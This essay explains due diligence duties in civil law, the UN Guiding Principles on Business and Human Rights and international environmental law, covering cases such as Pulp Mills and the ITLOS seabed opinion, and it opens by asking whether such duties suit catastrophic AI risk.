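# Due Diligence Duties in Human Rights and Environmental Law, and Whether They Suit Catastrophic AI Risk

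## Duties of conduct and duties of result

In human rights and environmental law, a due diligence duty obliges a company or a state to look for harm connected with its activities and to take fitting steps against it. It does not oblige anyone to ensure that no harm occurs. A clothing company that searched its suppliers' factories properly for danger, and acted properly on what it found, has met the duty even if a fire later injures a worker in one of them. A company that never looked has breached it, whether or not anyone came to harm. Duties built in this way are process duties, which lawyers also call obligations of conduct or of means. A duty of result requires a stated outcome, and the failure of that outcome is the breach. (In business, "due diligence" usually means the investigation of a company before someone buys it, which is a separate subject.)

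Three bodies of law rely on duties of conduct. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what companies should do to find and address their effects on people's rights. International environmental law obliges states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the environment. The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, which the EU narrowed in February 2026, requires large companies to look for harm in their own operations and among their business partners. It classes its main duties as obligations of means. Legislators now place similar duties on developers of the most capable AI models, where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, and it is far from obvious that a duty to try carefully is enough.

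### The doctor and the carrier

The standard illustration comes from civil law, the family of legal systems built on codes. A doctor promises to treat a patient with care but cannot promise that the patient will recover, so the patient's death alone does not show that the doctor broke the contract. A carrier promises that the goods will arrive and breaks the contract if they never do, however carefully the driver drove.

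A duty of conduct requires more than good intentions. In its Mercier ruling of 1936, France's highest civil court held that a doctor owes the patient conscientious and attentive treatment that accords with the established findings of science, and is liable for even an unintended lapse. The standard is what a competent doctor would have done, so a doctor who is sincere but incompetent breaches the duty. Diesse (2004), in *Les applications de l’article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004*, treats the ruling as a landmark in the history of the code.

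The French jurist René Demogue proposed the terms *obligations de moyens* (of means) and *obligations de résultat* (of result) for the two kinds of duty in a 1925 treatise. On one account, he was resolving a contradiction in the Civil Code of 1804. Article 1137 required anyone looking after a thing to take the care of a "good father of a family", meaning a reasonably careful person, so liability depended on fault. Article 1147 made a party who had not performed a contract pay damages, however careful they had been, unless they could prove an outside cause. The two articles do not conflict if they concern different kinds of promise. Diesse finds another account no less convincing, in which Demogue, who preferred studying judgments to parsing the code, noticed that the law sometimes required only ordinary diligence and sometimes a definite act. The distinction still rests on scholarship and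 case law, and even the 2016 reform of French contract law did not write it into the code.

Chance is one criterion courts use to decide which kind of duty a contract contains. They tend to find a duty of means where the outcome depends on things the promising party does not control, as recovery from an illness does. Another criterion is the part the other party plays. A court in Amiens held in 1955 that the operator of a fairground ride has a duty of result for the safety of customers who merely sit in it, but only a duty of means towards those who take a particularly active part. One contract can also contain both kinds of duty. A dentist, for example, owes careful treatment and a dental appliance that works.

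### What a claimant must prove

Judges adopted Demogue's distinction largely because it settles who has to prove what. Under a duty of result, the claimant must prove that the promised outcome did not come about, but need not show fault. A civil court in Moulins stated this rule in 1954, adding that the other party can still avoid liability by proving an outside cause or *force majeure*, an event beyond its control. Proof of careful conduct is not a defence. For example, a seller whose goods never reached the buyer has to show that something outside the seller's responsibility prevented delivery.

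Under a duty of means, the burden of proof moves to the patient, who must show that the doctor's treatment fell short of proper care, and a bad outcome is not enough to show this. The doctor can respond that a reasonable member of the same profession would have done no more in the same circumstances. The patient has the harder task, because most of the evidence about what the doctor did and knew is held by the doctor.

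French judges have partly overcome that difficulty by attaching secondary duties to the main one, such as a doctor's duty to inform the patient beforehand and obtain consent. Diesse observes that these secondary duties are very often duties of result. A patient who cannot prove careless surgery may still be able to prove that nobody explained the risks. But this approach has blurred the distinction between duties of means and duties of result. French lawyers now speak of "reinforced" duties of means and "attenuated" duties of result, and Diesse complains that the distinction is still very uncertain after decades of use.

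### The terms in international law

A decision in the African human rights case-law database of IHRDA, the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa, also uses the example of a doctor to separate a duty of diligence from a duty of result. At the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, Roberto Ago was special rapporteur on state responsibility. He took damage out of the definition of a state's responsibility, so that a state could be in breach before anyone had suffered a loss. He also brought the distinction between means and result into the commission's work, but changed its meaning. His scheme sorted duties by how freely a state may choose its methods, which a text in the case-law collection of CEJIL, the Center for Justice and International Law, describes as the "degree of freedom given to the obligor". A duty of conduct in Ago's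 sense prescribes the exact steps, and a duty of result leaves them open. Demogue's doctor, by contrast, owes a duty of means but chooses the treatment. Dupuy (1999), in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, argued that Ago's classification needed to be reassessed against its civil-law origin.

International courts today generally use the terms much as Demogue did. The International Court of Justice (2025), in its advisory opinion on climate change, tests compliance with duties of conduct by whether a state exercised due diligence and used its best efforts. The opinion cites earlier judgments on genocide, river pollution and shared waters in which the court had already found the distinction useful. It adds that the line between the two kinds of duty is not always sharp, and that neither kind is inherently more onerous. A duty of conduct could demand much more than a duty to achieve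 an easy result. In environmental law it requires states "to use all the means at [their] disposal", and a state that leaves such means unused acts wrongfully, as A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* explains.

For states, due diligence often concerns the conduct of others. A 2024 International Law Commission document links due diligence in human rights law to a state's duty to protect people under its jurisdiction and to exercise control over companies in line with the Guiding Principles.

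### Why legislators choose process duties

The Amiens ride suggests one reason. A company that buys shirts, cobalt or cocoa causes much of its harm through other parties, such as a supplier that locks the fire exits or a subcontractor that hires children. The buyer can influence these parties but does not direct them, so a duty to guarantee their conduct would hold it responsible for choices it could not have prevented. Legislators also do not know in advance what form the harm will take, because it varies by industry and country, and the company usually knows far more about its own business than any regulator does.

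*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules intervene when the firm acts, and prescribe equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based rules set requirements for the output, such as a limit on what leaves the chimney, and let the firm decide how to meet them. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage. They require the firm to identify hazards, draw up measures against them, train its staff, monitor the outcome and correct what goes wrong, but let the firm choose the measures.

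A performance rule works if the regulator can measure the output at reasonable cost. A technology rule works if firms are similar and their methods stable enough for one prescription to suit them all. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely, both work less well, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules. In one of their examples, American regulators began to require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process and write procedures to prevent it, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. In another, meat processors in the United States must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points at which they can eliminate those hazards or reduce them to an acceptable level, set a limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors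 had relied on sight and smell, which do not detect microbes well. Laboratory tests cannot replace the planning, because they cover few samples and some meat must ship before the results come back.

Human rights due diligence in its present form is newer than this theory, but it belongs in the third class. A French or German ministry cannot easily measure forced labour three tiers down a supply chain in another country, and no single method prevents it in both mining and garment-making.

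Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to work out when a regulator needs to require a firm both to plan and to carry out its plan. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C<sub>p</sub>. At that point it knows only the expected value, E(M), of the gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and it learns the actual value, M, after planning. The regulator can set one penalty, P<sub>1</sub>, for not planning and another, P<sub>2</sub>, for planning but not carrying out the plan. Without penalties, the firm plans if E(M) exceeds C<sub>p</sub> and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. If planning doesn't seem worth its cost but M is in fact positive, P<sub>1</sub> suffices, because a firm that has been made to plan will see that carrying out the plan is in its interest. If M is negative, the firm carries out the plan only if P<sub>2</sub> is larger than the loss. In their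 view, the most common case is probably that neither step is worthwhile for the firm, and the regulator then has to enforce both.

Penalizing a firm only for failing to act on what it finds can discourage it from looking, as their figures show. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected value of what it finds, E(M), is then $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force on the firm at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. A company held responsible only for the abuses it discovers among its suppliers has a similar incentive not to look, which is a good reason for due diligence laws to require companies to search for abuses as well as respond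 to them.

### Procedure, adequate care and outcome

The examples of the doctor and the carrier don't cover another kind of duty common in modern statutes, the duty to produce a document or complete a set step. Suppose a foreign supplier keeps its fire exits locked. A purely procedural duty might require the buyer to publish a fire safety plan every year, and publishing any plan, however poor, would satisfy it. A duty of adequate care requires the buyer to take the steps that a competent company in its position would take to get the exits open. The plan is then only evidence, and a court can still find the buyer's efforts inadequate, for instance because its inspectors always announced their visits a week ahead. Under a duty of result, the exits must be open, and the buyer is liable for a locked one unless it can prove an outside cause.

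Climate law contains all three. Parties to the Paris Agreement must prepare, communicate and maintain national climate plans. The International Court of Justice calls this an obligation of result, and formally it is one, since a state either has communicated a plan or has not. But the required result is a document, not a quantity of emissions, so in practice the duty is procedural. The same states also have a duty of adequate care, since they must "act with due diligence in taking measures", axiom of the Court's opinion highlighted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further and committed certain developed countries to individual, quantified limits on their emissions.

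Management-based rules can require only that a firm follow a procedure, or they can also require adequate care. A Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan how to use less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but it does not require firms to follow the plans. The American meat rules are stricter: a processor violates them if its plan does not meet the government's requirements, and also if it ships contaminated food. In *Management-Based Regulation*, a 2001 working-paper version of their argument, Coglianese and Lazer have the government supply general guidelines for judging private management. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, likewise reserve to government the power to oversee whether a firm's internal management is adequate. Both approaches need someone who is able to make that judgement.

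Most disputes about due diligence laws concern whether the law requires a procedure or adequate care, and the wording often supports either reading. Even the Massachusetts regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which sets a standard for the quality of the planning as well as requiring that it be done. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors have difficulty applying such vague standards without being arbitrary, while detailed standards remove the flexibility that justified the approach. The inspectors' competence matters as much as the drafting. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its jurisdiction, yet a 2002 government audit found that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' contamination plans. An inspector who cannot judge a plan's quality can still check that it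 exists, so a duty of adequate care may become a procedural one even if the text of the law stays the same.

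## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

Companies are not inspected for compliance with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and courts cannot fine them for ignoring the Principles. But several laws, including the EU directive, have since turned versions of the Principles' steps into legal duties, so the exact content of those steps matters. Scholars disagree about how the Principles apply to a company that took every reasonable step and still harmed someone.

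### Origins and legal status

An expert body under the UN Commission on Human Rights drafted an earlier set of rules, the Norms of 2003, which would have bound companies directly under international law. The Norms would have given companies the same range of duties that states accept by treaty, including duties to promote human rights and secure their fulfilment. The draft deeply divided businesses and human rights groups, few governments supported it, and the commission declined to act on it. In 2005 the commission created the post of special representative on business and human rights, which went to John Ruggie, a Harvard professor of international affairs. Human rights groups repeatedly asked him to build on the Norms. In his *response to FIDH*, an international federation of such groups, Ruggie called the Norms "the analytical equivalent of quicksand" and added that neither governments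 nor business had shown any interest in building on them.

In June 2008 Ruggie made a single recommendation to the Human Rights Council, the commission's successor: that it support a framework he called "Protect, Respect and Remedy". Under it, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy. The council welcomed the framework unanimously and asked him for practical recommendations. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally. The council endorsed the resulting principles on 16 June 2011. Neither it nor the commission had ever before endorsed a normative text that governments had not negotiated themselves, as Ruggie and Sherman (2017), in *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’ in the UN Guiding Principles*,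 point out. (John Sherman was a senior legal adviser to the mandate.)

The Principles create no new obligations in international law. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) describes their contribution as working out what existing standards imply and combining them in one scheme. The principles for states restate a binding duty of conduct. A state is not responsible for every abuse by a private company, but it may be in breach if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse. Companies instead have a "responsibility", which Ruggie and Sherman trace to a social norm. A company needs a "social license", meaning the acceptance of the people around it, as well as legal permission to operate.

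A company's legal liability for falling short depends mainly on national law. The responsibility applies even where local law is weak, and a company cannot escape it by declining to make a commitment.

### What the responsibility covers

Under Principle 11, a company should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any harm to them in which it is involved. Principle 12 applies this to all internationally recognised human rights, which means at least those in the Universal Declaration, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the International Labour Organization's core principles on work. A company can harm even rights that seem to be matters for states alone. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN interpretive guide that Ruggie helped to develop, gives the example of a company that damages a person's right to a fair trial by obstructing evidence or interfering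 with witnesses. The guide also rules out any equivalent of a carbon offset for human rights, so a mining company that pollutes a village well cannot make up for it by paying for a school.

Under Principle 14, every business has a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever its size. A small firm may use simpler procedures, but the severity of the harm it might do matters more than its size. For example, a metals trader that has fewer than ten staff but buys from a conflict zone needs procedures that match that risk.

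### The steps in working order

A company begins with a policy commitment (Principle 16). Its most senior level approves a public statement of what the company expects of its staff and business partners. The company then has to apply the commitment in the departments whose decisions affect people. If a construction company rewards its site managers only for speed, they have a reason to ignore the rights of the people living on the site, whatever the policy contains.

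Principles 17 to 21 cover human rights due diligence, which starts with assessing impacts. The aim is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people", so a general report on a country's labour problems would not be enough. The company should assess impacts before it enters a new activity or relationship, before major decisions, and periodically after that. It should consult the people it might harm, in a way that allows for language and other barriers, because managers can easily misjudge what matters to those people. For example, a company may see the loss of unfarmed land as a small harm that money can cover, while an indigenous community may see the land as central to its culture and beliefs.

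Because a company with thousands of suppliers cannot assess them all, the commentary to Principle 17 lets it identify the areas of greatest risk and start there, for example with crops from a region known for child labour. However, the United Nations guide warns that others may challenge a company, possibly in court, over abuses it did not know about but should reasonably have discovered. This partly removes the incentive, shown in Coglianese and Lazer's model, to avoid looking.

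The company must then act on what it has found (Principle 19). It has to make someone at the right level responsible for each problem and give them a budget and the authority to change things. Principle 20 requires the company to track whether its response is working, using indicators and feedback from the people concerned. Ruggie suggests using surveys, complaint channels and audits, although critics doubt how much factory audits detect.

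Under Principle 21, a company should be ready to explain publicly how it deals with its impacts, and should report formally if its business carries a risk of severe ones. It must give enough information for an outsider to judge whether its response was adequate, and a list of policies would not be enough. The information also must not endanger anyone, for example by identifying a worker who complained.

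Remedy comes last (Principle 22) and is formally separate from due diligence, which aims to prevent harm. Remediation puts right harm that has occurred, through an apology, restitution, compensation or a guarantee that it will not happen again. A company can provide remedy through its own complaints procedure if the procedure is fair, but alleged crimes will typically need to go to court.

Under Principle 23, a company operating where national law conflicts with human rights should obey the law but honour the principles behind those rights as far as it can, and be able to show its efforts. It should also treat any risk of involvement in gross abuses, such as slavery or torture, as a legal compliance issue.

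### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company must do about a particular harm depends on how the company is involved. The Principles distinguish three degrees of involvement. The examples below come from the United Nations guide.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A factory exposes its workers to hazards without adequate safety equipment | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
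| Contributing | A buyer changes an order at the last minute but keeps the old deadline and price, and the supplier breaks labour standards to deliver | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| Directly linked | A supplier breaks its contract with a clothing retailer by giving embroidery to children who work at home | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm | Not required, though the company may help |

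The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most in practice, because a company that is only linked need not provide a remedy. It can also be hard to draw. Suppose the supplier in the last example gave the embroidery to children because the retailer had suddenly halved the delivery time. The retailer would then look more like a contributor, even though the supplier did the same thing. Because remedies cost money, companies have a reason to describe themselves as linked when they may have contributed.

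In the Principles, leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company should use any leverage it has, and look for ways to gain it if it has none. For example, a retailer that buys 5% of a factory's output may be unable to get the fire exits unlocked by asking, but it could offer to pay for training or new doors, or join with the factory's other customers. In its action plan on the Principles, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 17*, the Czech government also recommends working through trade unions, business associations and public authorities.

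If none of this works, the company should consider ending the relationship. It doesn't have to do so automatically, because leaving can also do harm. If the retailer left, the workers might lose their jobs, or remain behind the same locked exits with one fewer customer pressing for change. The Guiding Principles therefore require the company to take account of credible assessments of how leaving would affect people.

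Ending the relationship is harder if it is "crucial", meaning that the supplier provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative source exists. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce it, and must be prepared to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences. But the Principles set no deadline, so a company can stay for a long time even if its efforts achieve little.

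### Risk to people and the order of action

Human rights due diligence covers the risks a company poses to other people, whereas ordinary corporate risk management covers risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits, strikes and lost customers. A company may use its existing risk system for due diligence, but only if the system includes risks to people that have no material effect on the company. The two kinds of risk often overlap, since an abuse that becomes public can cost the company money. They differ most clearly where the victims are poor, far away and unlikely to sue.

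Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every impact at once should begin with those that are most severe or that would become irremediable if it delayed. Severity depends on how grave the impact is (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope) and whether they can be restored to their earlier position. An impact can be severe on only one of these criteria. Compensation makes an impact remediable only to the extent that it can restore the people affected, so a death is irremediable even if the company can pay compensation for it.

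This ordering differs from the usual method of multiplying an event's probability by its cost. Suppose a retailer learns that one supplier underpays 400 workers and another locks its fire exits. The underpayment is certain, while a fire may never happen. If the retailer ranked the two problems by their expected cost to itself, the wage claims could easily come first. Principle 24 puts the fire exits first because a death cannot be remedied, while back pay can largely make up for missing wages.

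In some circumstances, probability can still affect the order in which a company addresses harms, but the United Nations guide says that a low probability does not offset a high severity. A company also may not simply compare the cost of preventing a harm with what it would pay if held to account for it.

However, Ruggie explains in the commentary that this ranking is relative, with each impact's severity judged against the other impacts the company has identified. Principle 24 therefore determines which problem a company tackles first, but does not set a level of risk at which it must stop an activity. For that, a company has to go back to Principle 19, under which a company that may cause a harm should take "the necessary steps" to prevent it. If no safeguard could prevent the harm, those steps would presumably include giving up the activity, but the text does not state this.

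### Two meanings of due diligence

In *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles*, the article Ruggie and Sherman were replying to, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the Principles use "due diligence" to mean two different things. Business people understand it as a process for finding and managing risks, while human rights lawyers understand it as a standard of care. That standard goes back to the *diligens paterfamilias* of Roman law, the prudent head of a household, who resembles the "good father of a family" in the French Civil Code.

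Laws can include the process without the standard. Under the UK Modern Slavery Act 2015, larger companies must publish a yearly statement of their steps against slavery in their supply chains, but the act does not make them liable for slavery there. The US Securities Act of 1933 includes both. To escape liability for false statements in a share offering, directors must show that they investigated and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements.

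The two scholars can find ample evidence in the text of the Principles. Principles 15 and 17 call due diligence a process. But Ruggie's introduction describes the responsibility to respect as acting "with due diligence to avoid infringing on the rights of others", which sounds like a standard of care. Principles 11 to 13, which define the responsibility, do not mention due diligence at all.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale see two practical problems with this. First, companies may conclude that running the process is enough. They cite a 2012 guide from an oil and gas industry association that was presented as following the Principles but contained almost nothing on the basic responsibility to respect rights and nothing on remedy. Second, it is unclear when a company owes a remedy. If the responsibility is only to take reasonable care, a company that took such care but still harmed people owes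 them nothing.

Their solution is to apply a different standard to each kind of harm. A company is strictly responsible, regardless of fault, for its own adverse impacts. For harm done by third parties with which it has business relationships, it need only take reasonable steps. They point to Principle 13, under which a company should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm but only "seek to prevent" harm to which it is linked. Principle 22 also calls for remedy without mentioning fault. International human rights law treats states similarly. A state that violates rights itself cannot normally defend itself by showing that it was diligent, but diligence does limit its responsibility for abuses by private actors.

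They also make a practical argument, using the Bhopal disaster as an example. Union Carbide held the evidence of how well it had maintained its safety systems, so victims who had to prove carelessness would have faced the same difficulty as patients under a duty of means. Strict responsibility removes that difficulty. It also prevents a company that runs its own complaints procedure from escaping responsibility by claiming that an accident was unforeseeable.

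Ruggie and Sherman reject the diagnosis. They argue that the responsibility to respect rests on a social norm, so the history of due diligence in Roman law and in the law of states is irrelevant to it. The Principles define human rights due diligence in their own way, as a continuing effort to uncover and reduce risks to people. Ruggie and Sherman concede only that the wording of a 2009 progress report, which quoted a law dictionary's definition of due diligence as a standard of care, "may have been infelicitous". In their experience, companies struggle with due diligence because supply chains are complex, not because anyone misunderstands the term. They also object that the Principles recognise three kinds of involvement, while the critics see two. A company's responsibility for remedy follows from its involvement in the harm, whether or not it conducted due diligence.

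### A careful company that causes harm

Suppose a dye works discharges treated waste into a river that supplies a town's drinking water. The owner has consulted the residents, installed the treatment system that competent engineers recommended, and tested the water every day. Then a defect that nobody could reasonably have found lets chemicals through, and people fall ill.

If the owner had only a duty of care like the doctor's, it would owe the residents nothing. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale reject that result because, in their view, the owner has infringed the residents' rights by its own conduct and must provide a remedy. Ruggie and Sherman also reject it, since they see the owner as having caused the harm and therefore as having to take an active part in remediation. The commentary to Principle 22 supports both views, as it expressly covers harm that a company "has not foreseen or been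 able to prevent".

Ruggie and Sherman nevertheless claim that, under their critics' rule, a company that had conducted due diligence but had not foreseen the harm "would have no remediation responsibilities". This is wrong about the dye works case. Under the rule proposed in the article, companies are strictly responsible for their own impacts, and Ruggie and Sherman summarise it that way earlier in their reply. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale (2017), in *A rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie & John F. Sherman, III*, complain that the reply mischaracterises their central argument, and on this point the complaint is fair.

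Suppose a clothing company buys cloth from the dye works. If it checked the works carefully and did nothing to bring about the leak, it is only linked to the harm. Both sides agree that it need not provide a remedy but should use its leverage to prevent another leak.

The Principles don't settle whether the clothing company is responsible for remedying the harm if it never checked the works at all. Ruggie and Sherman read the article to mean that this failure would make the company responsible. Under the commentary to Principle 22, a company that is merely linked to the harm has no such responsibility, however careless it was. But the commentary to Principle 13 defines a company's activities to include omissions, so a failure to check might itself count as contributing.

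The argument for distinguishing three kinds of involvement is also strongest for contribution. If a buyer's last-minute changes lead a supplier to force its staff to work overtime, the buyer has acted, but the supplier has directly harmed the workers. This case is hard to place in a scheme that separates a company's own impacts from those of third parties. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale probably mean to treat it as the buyer's own impact, since they rely on the part of Principle 13 that covers contributing. Their rejoinder lists the extent of responsibility for contributing among the main issues in dispute.

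The two sides are therefore further apart on method than on results. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale have the better case on the wording, which switches between a process and a standard. But Ruggie and Sherman's reading of Principle 22 already leads to remedy in the case that worried their critics most. The due diligence steps resemble a process duty, while the responsibility to remedy depends on what happened to people. That responsibility is in one respect stricter than the carrier's duty of result, because the commentary contains no exception for *force majeure*. An outside event might still show that the company did not cause the harm.

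### Due diligence and legal liability

National law, not the Guiding Principles, determines whether the residents could win damages in court. In the commentary to Principle 17, Ruggie expects appropriate due diligence to help a company respond to a legal claim by showing that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in the abuse. But he cautions companies not to assume that due diligence will, by itself, "automatically and fully absolve them from liability" for causing or contributing to abuses. In a 2010 report, which Bonnitcha and McCorquodale quote, he had taken the same position on claims under the Alien Tort Statute, an American law that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law.

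The dye works' records of daily testing might thus defeat a negligence claim, but they would be no defence if the law made polluters liable without fault. The commentary is compatible with either rule, but a legislature would depart from the Principles if it gave companies automatic immunity for completing due diligence.

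## The care states owe under international environmental law

The Guiding Principles leave a company's liability to national law, but international law itself imposes a duty of care on states. A state must take proper care to stop activities on its territory, or under its control elsewhere, from causing significant harm to the environment of other states or of areas such as the high seas. This duty of prevention is part of customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as law, so it binds them without a treaty. Private companies run most of the smelters, mills and mines concerned, so in practice a state exercises this care largely by regulating those companies.

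### From injury to care

The first ruling concerned a smelter at Trail in western Canada, whose fumes damaged farms in the United States. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury in another country. They limited the rule to cases with serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. Read literally, the rule comes close to a duty of result, and it gives the neighbouring state little help before the damage occurs.

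The International Court of Justice later moved the test towards the state's conduct. Its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which followed mine damage to British warships in Albanian waters, held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 1996 the court extended the environmental duty to areas beyond any state's control. Its 2007 judgment on genocide held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it, a standard the court now applies to the environment as well. The court's 2025 climate opinion reviews most of this history.

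Under the modern duty, a neighbouring state can complain about a risk before anyone has suffered damage. But it has to show that the other state's care was inadequate, much as a patient suing a doctor must show that the doctor's care was.

### Pulp Mills and the separate procedural duties

Both effects appear in the leading judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the river that forms its border with Argentina, but only one, the Orion mill, went into operation. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission (CARU) of such plans and to notify the other country through it. The court examined these procedural obligations separately from the substantive obligation to protect the river.

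The procedural part of the case depended on when Uruguay had to inform the commission. A state must do so once its environmental authority is considering the project for an initial permit, and before the authority grants that permit. The International Court of Justice explained that the information at this stage only has to let the commission decide whether the plan needs the full co-operation procedure. It does not have to establish how the mill will affect the water. The commission asked Uruguay for the information several times, but Uruguay issued the permits without supplying it.

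Argentina lost its pollution claim. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, quotes the International Court of Justice's finding that there was "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence since the Orion mill opened in November 2007. The court voted 13 to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations and 11 to 3 that it had not breached its substantive ones, according to the press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). It decided that declaring the procedural breach wrongful was sufficient redress for it. Argentina had wanted the mill dismantled, but it stayed open.

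A state that skips the required steps can therefore lose its case and pay nothing. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the separation of procedure from substance as artificial and object that it blocked compensation. Their criticism has merit, because a neighbour is informed so that it can influence the project while the plans can still change, and a declaration made after the mill has opened cannot restore that chance. The judgment is also hard to reconcile with its own reasoning. According to McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, the court linked notification of new projects to the customary duty of due diligence. If notification is part of that duty, a state that failed to notify did not take all the care it owed.

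The separation did help Argentina in one respect, however. Argentina could prove from the dates of the permits that Uruguay had sent no information, whereas proving pollution required years of measurements. If the procedural duties had counted only as evidence about pollution, Argentina would probably have lost altogether.

The same judgment made environmental impact assessment a general requirement. A state fails to exercise due diligence if it does not assess the effects of a planned industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. The court extended this requirement to other kinds of activity in 2015, and its climate opinion lists assessment, notification and consultation among the procedural steps. States must notify and consult when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and they need the other state's views to work out suitable precautions. General international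 law leaves the content of an assessment to each state, which sets it in its own law or when it authorises the project, in proportion to the project's size and likely effects. The state must also exercise due diligence in carrying out the assessment, so a perfunctory one would not be enough.

### Greater danger, greater care

No state owns the deep seabed beyond national waters. A company may mine it only if a state sponsors the company, and the sponsor then has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains what this responsibility involves. It is an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

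The chamber thought it unreasonable to hold a sponsoring state liable for every violation by the company, but unsatisfactory to excuse the state just because the company's acts are not its own. It therefore read the state's responsibility as a duty to do its utmost to make the company comply. Under the convention, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage the company causes by breaking the rules if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. A tribunal can still find those measures inadequate.

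The sponsoring state owes more care for riskier activities. Searching for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than extracting it. Different minerals may also call for different standards of care.

The standard also rises with knowledge, as the mining regulations show. The rules for polymetallic nodules (lumps of metal-bearing rock) referred to the best technology available to the company. Later rules for sulphide deposits required "best environmental practices", a higher standard that the chamber attributed to advances in science. It added that states should interpret the older rules in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to. A sponsor that was diligent when it approved a nodule project could therefore fall below the standard a few years later without changing anything.

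The chamber also refused to hold poorer sponsoring states to a generally lower standard. It feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in whichever states demanded least, leading to the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience". It allowed differences only where a particular rule refers to a state's capabilities. The later climate opinions take capability into account much more broadly. This is fairer to countries that lack laboratories and inspectors, but it weakens the protection against companies choosing the most lenient regulator.

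The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) address the risk of sudden catastrophe, which mining seabed nodules or sulphides does not pose. The articles cover lawful activities that might, through their physical consequences, cause significant harm in another country. Their definition of risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. They therefore cover a tannery that will probably pollute a river downstream, as well as a dam that is very unlikely to burst but would flood a city across the border if it did.

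Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. According to the commentary, the care required is proportional to the danger. For ultrahazardous activities, such as running a nuclear reactor, states must take much greater care in designing the rules and enforce them much more vigorously. The duty is still one of conduct rather than result, so a state that had regulated a reactor with exemplary care would have met it even if the reactor exploded. The articles also set no level of risk at which a state must refuse to permit an activity.

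The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The UN's web page for the commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Their influence has come through the courts. The Seabed Disputes Chamber relied on the commentary to the articles to explain due diligence, and the International Court of Justice cited the commentary in 2025 on how a state's resources affect the care expected of it.

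### Acting on incomplete evidence

A state often has to decide whether to license an activity before anyone knows how dangerous it is. If a neighbouring state first had to meet the standard of proof in the Trail Smelter award, protection would come too late. The precautionary principle lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify action. Under its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

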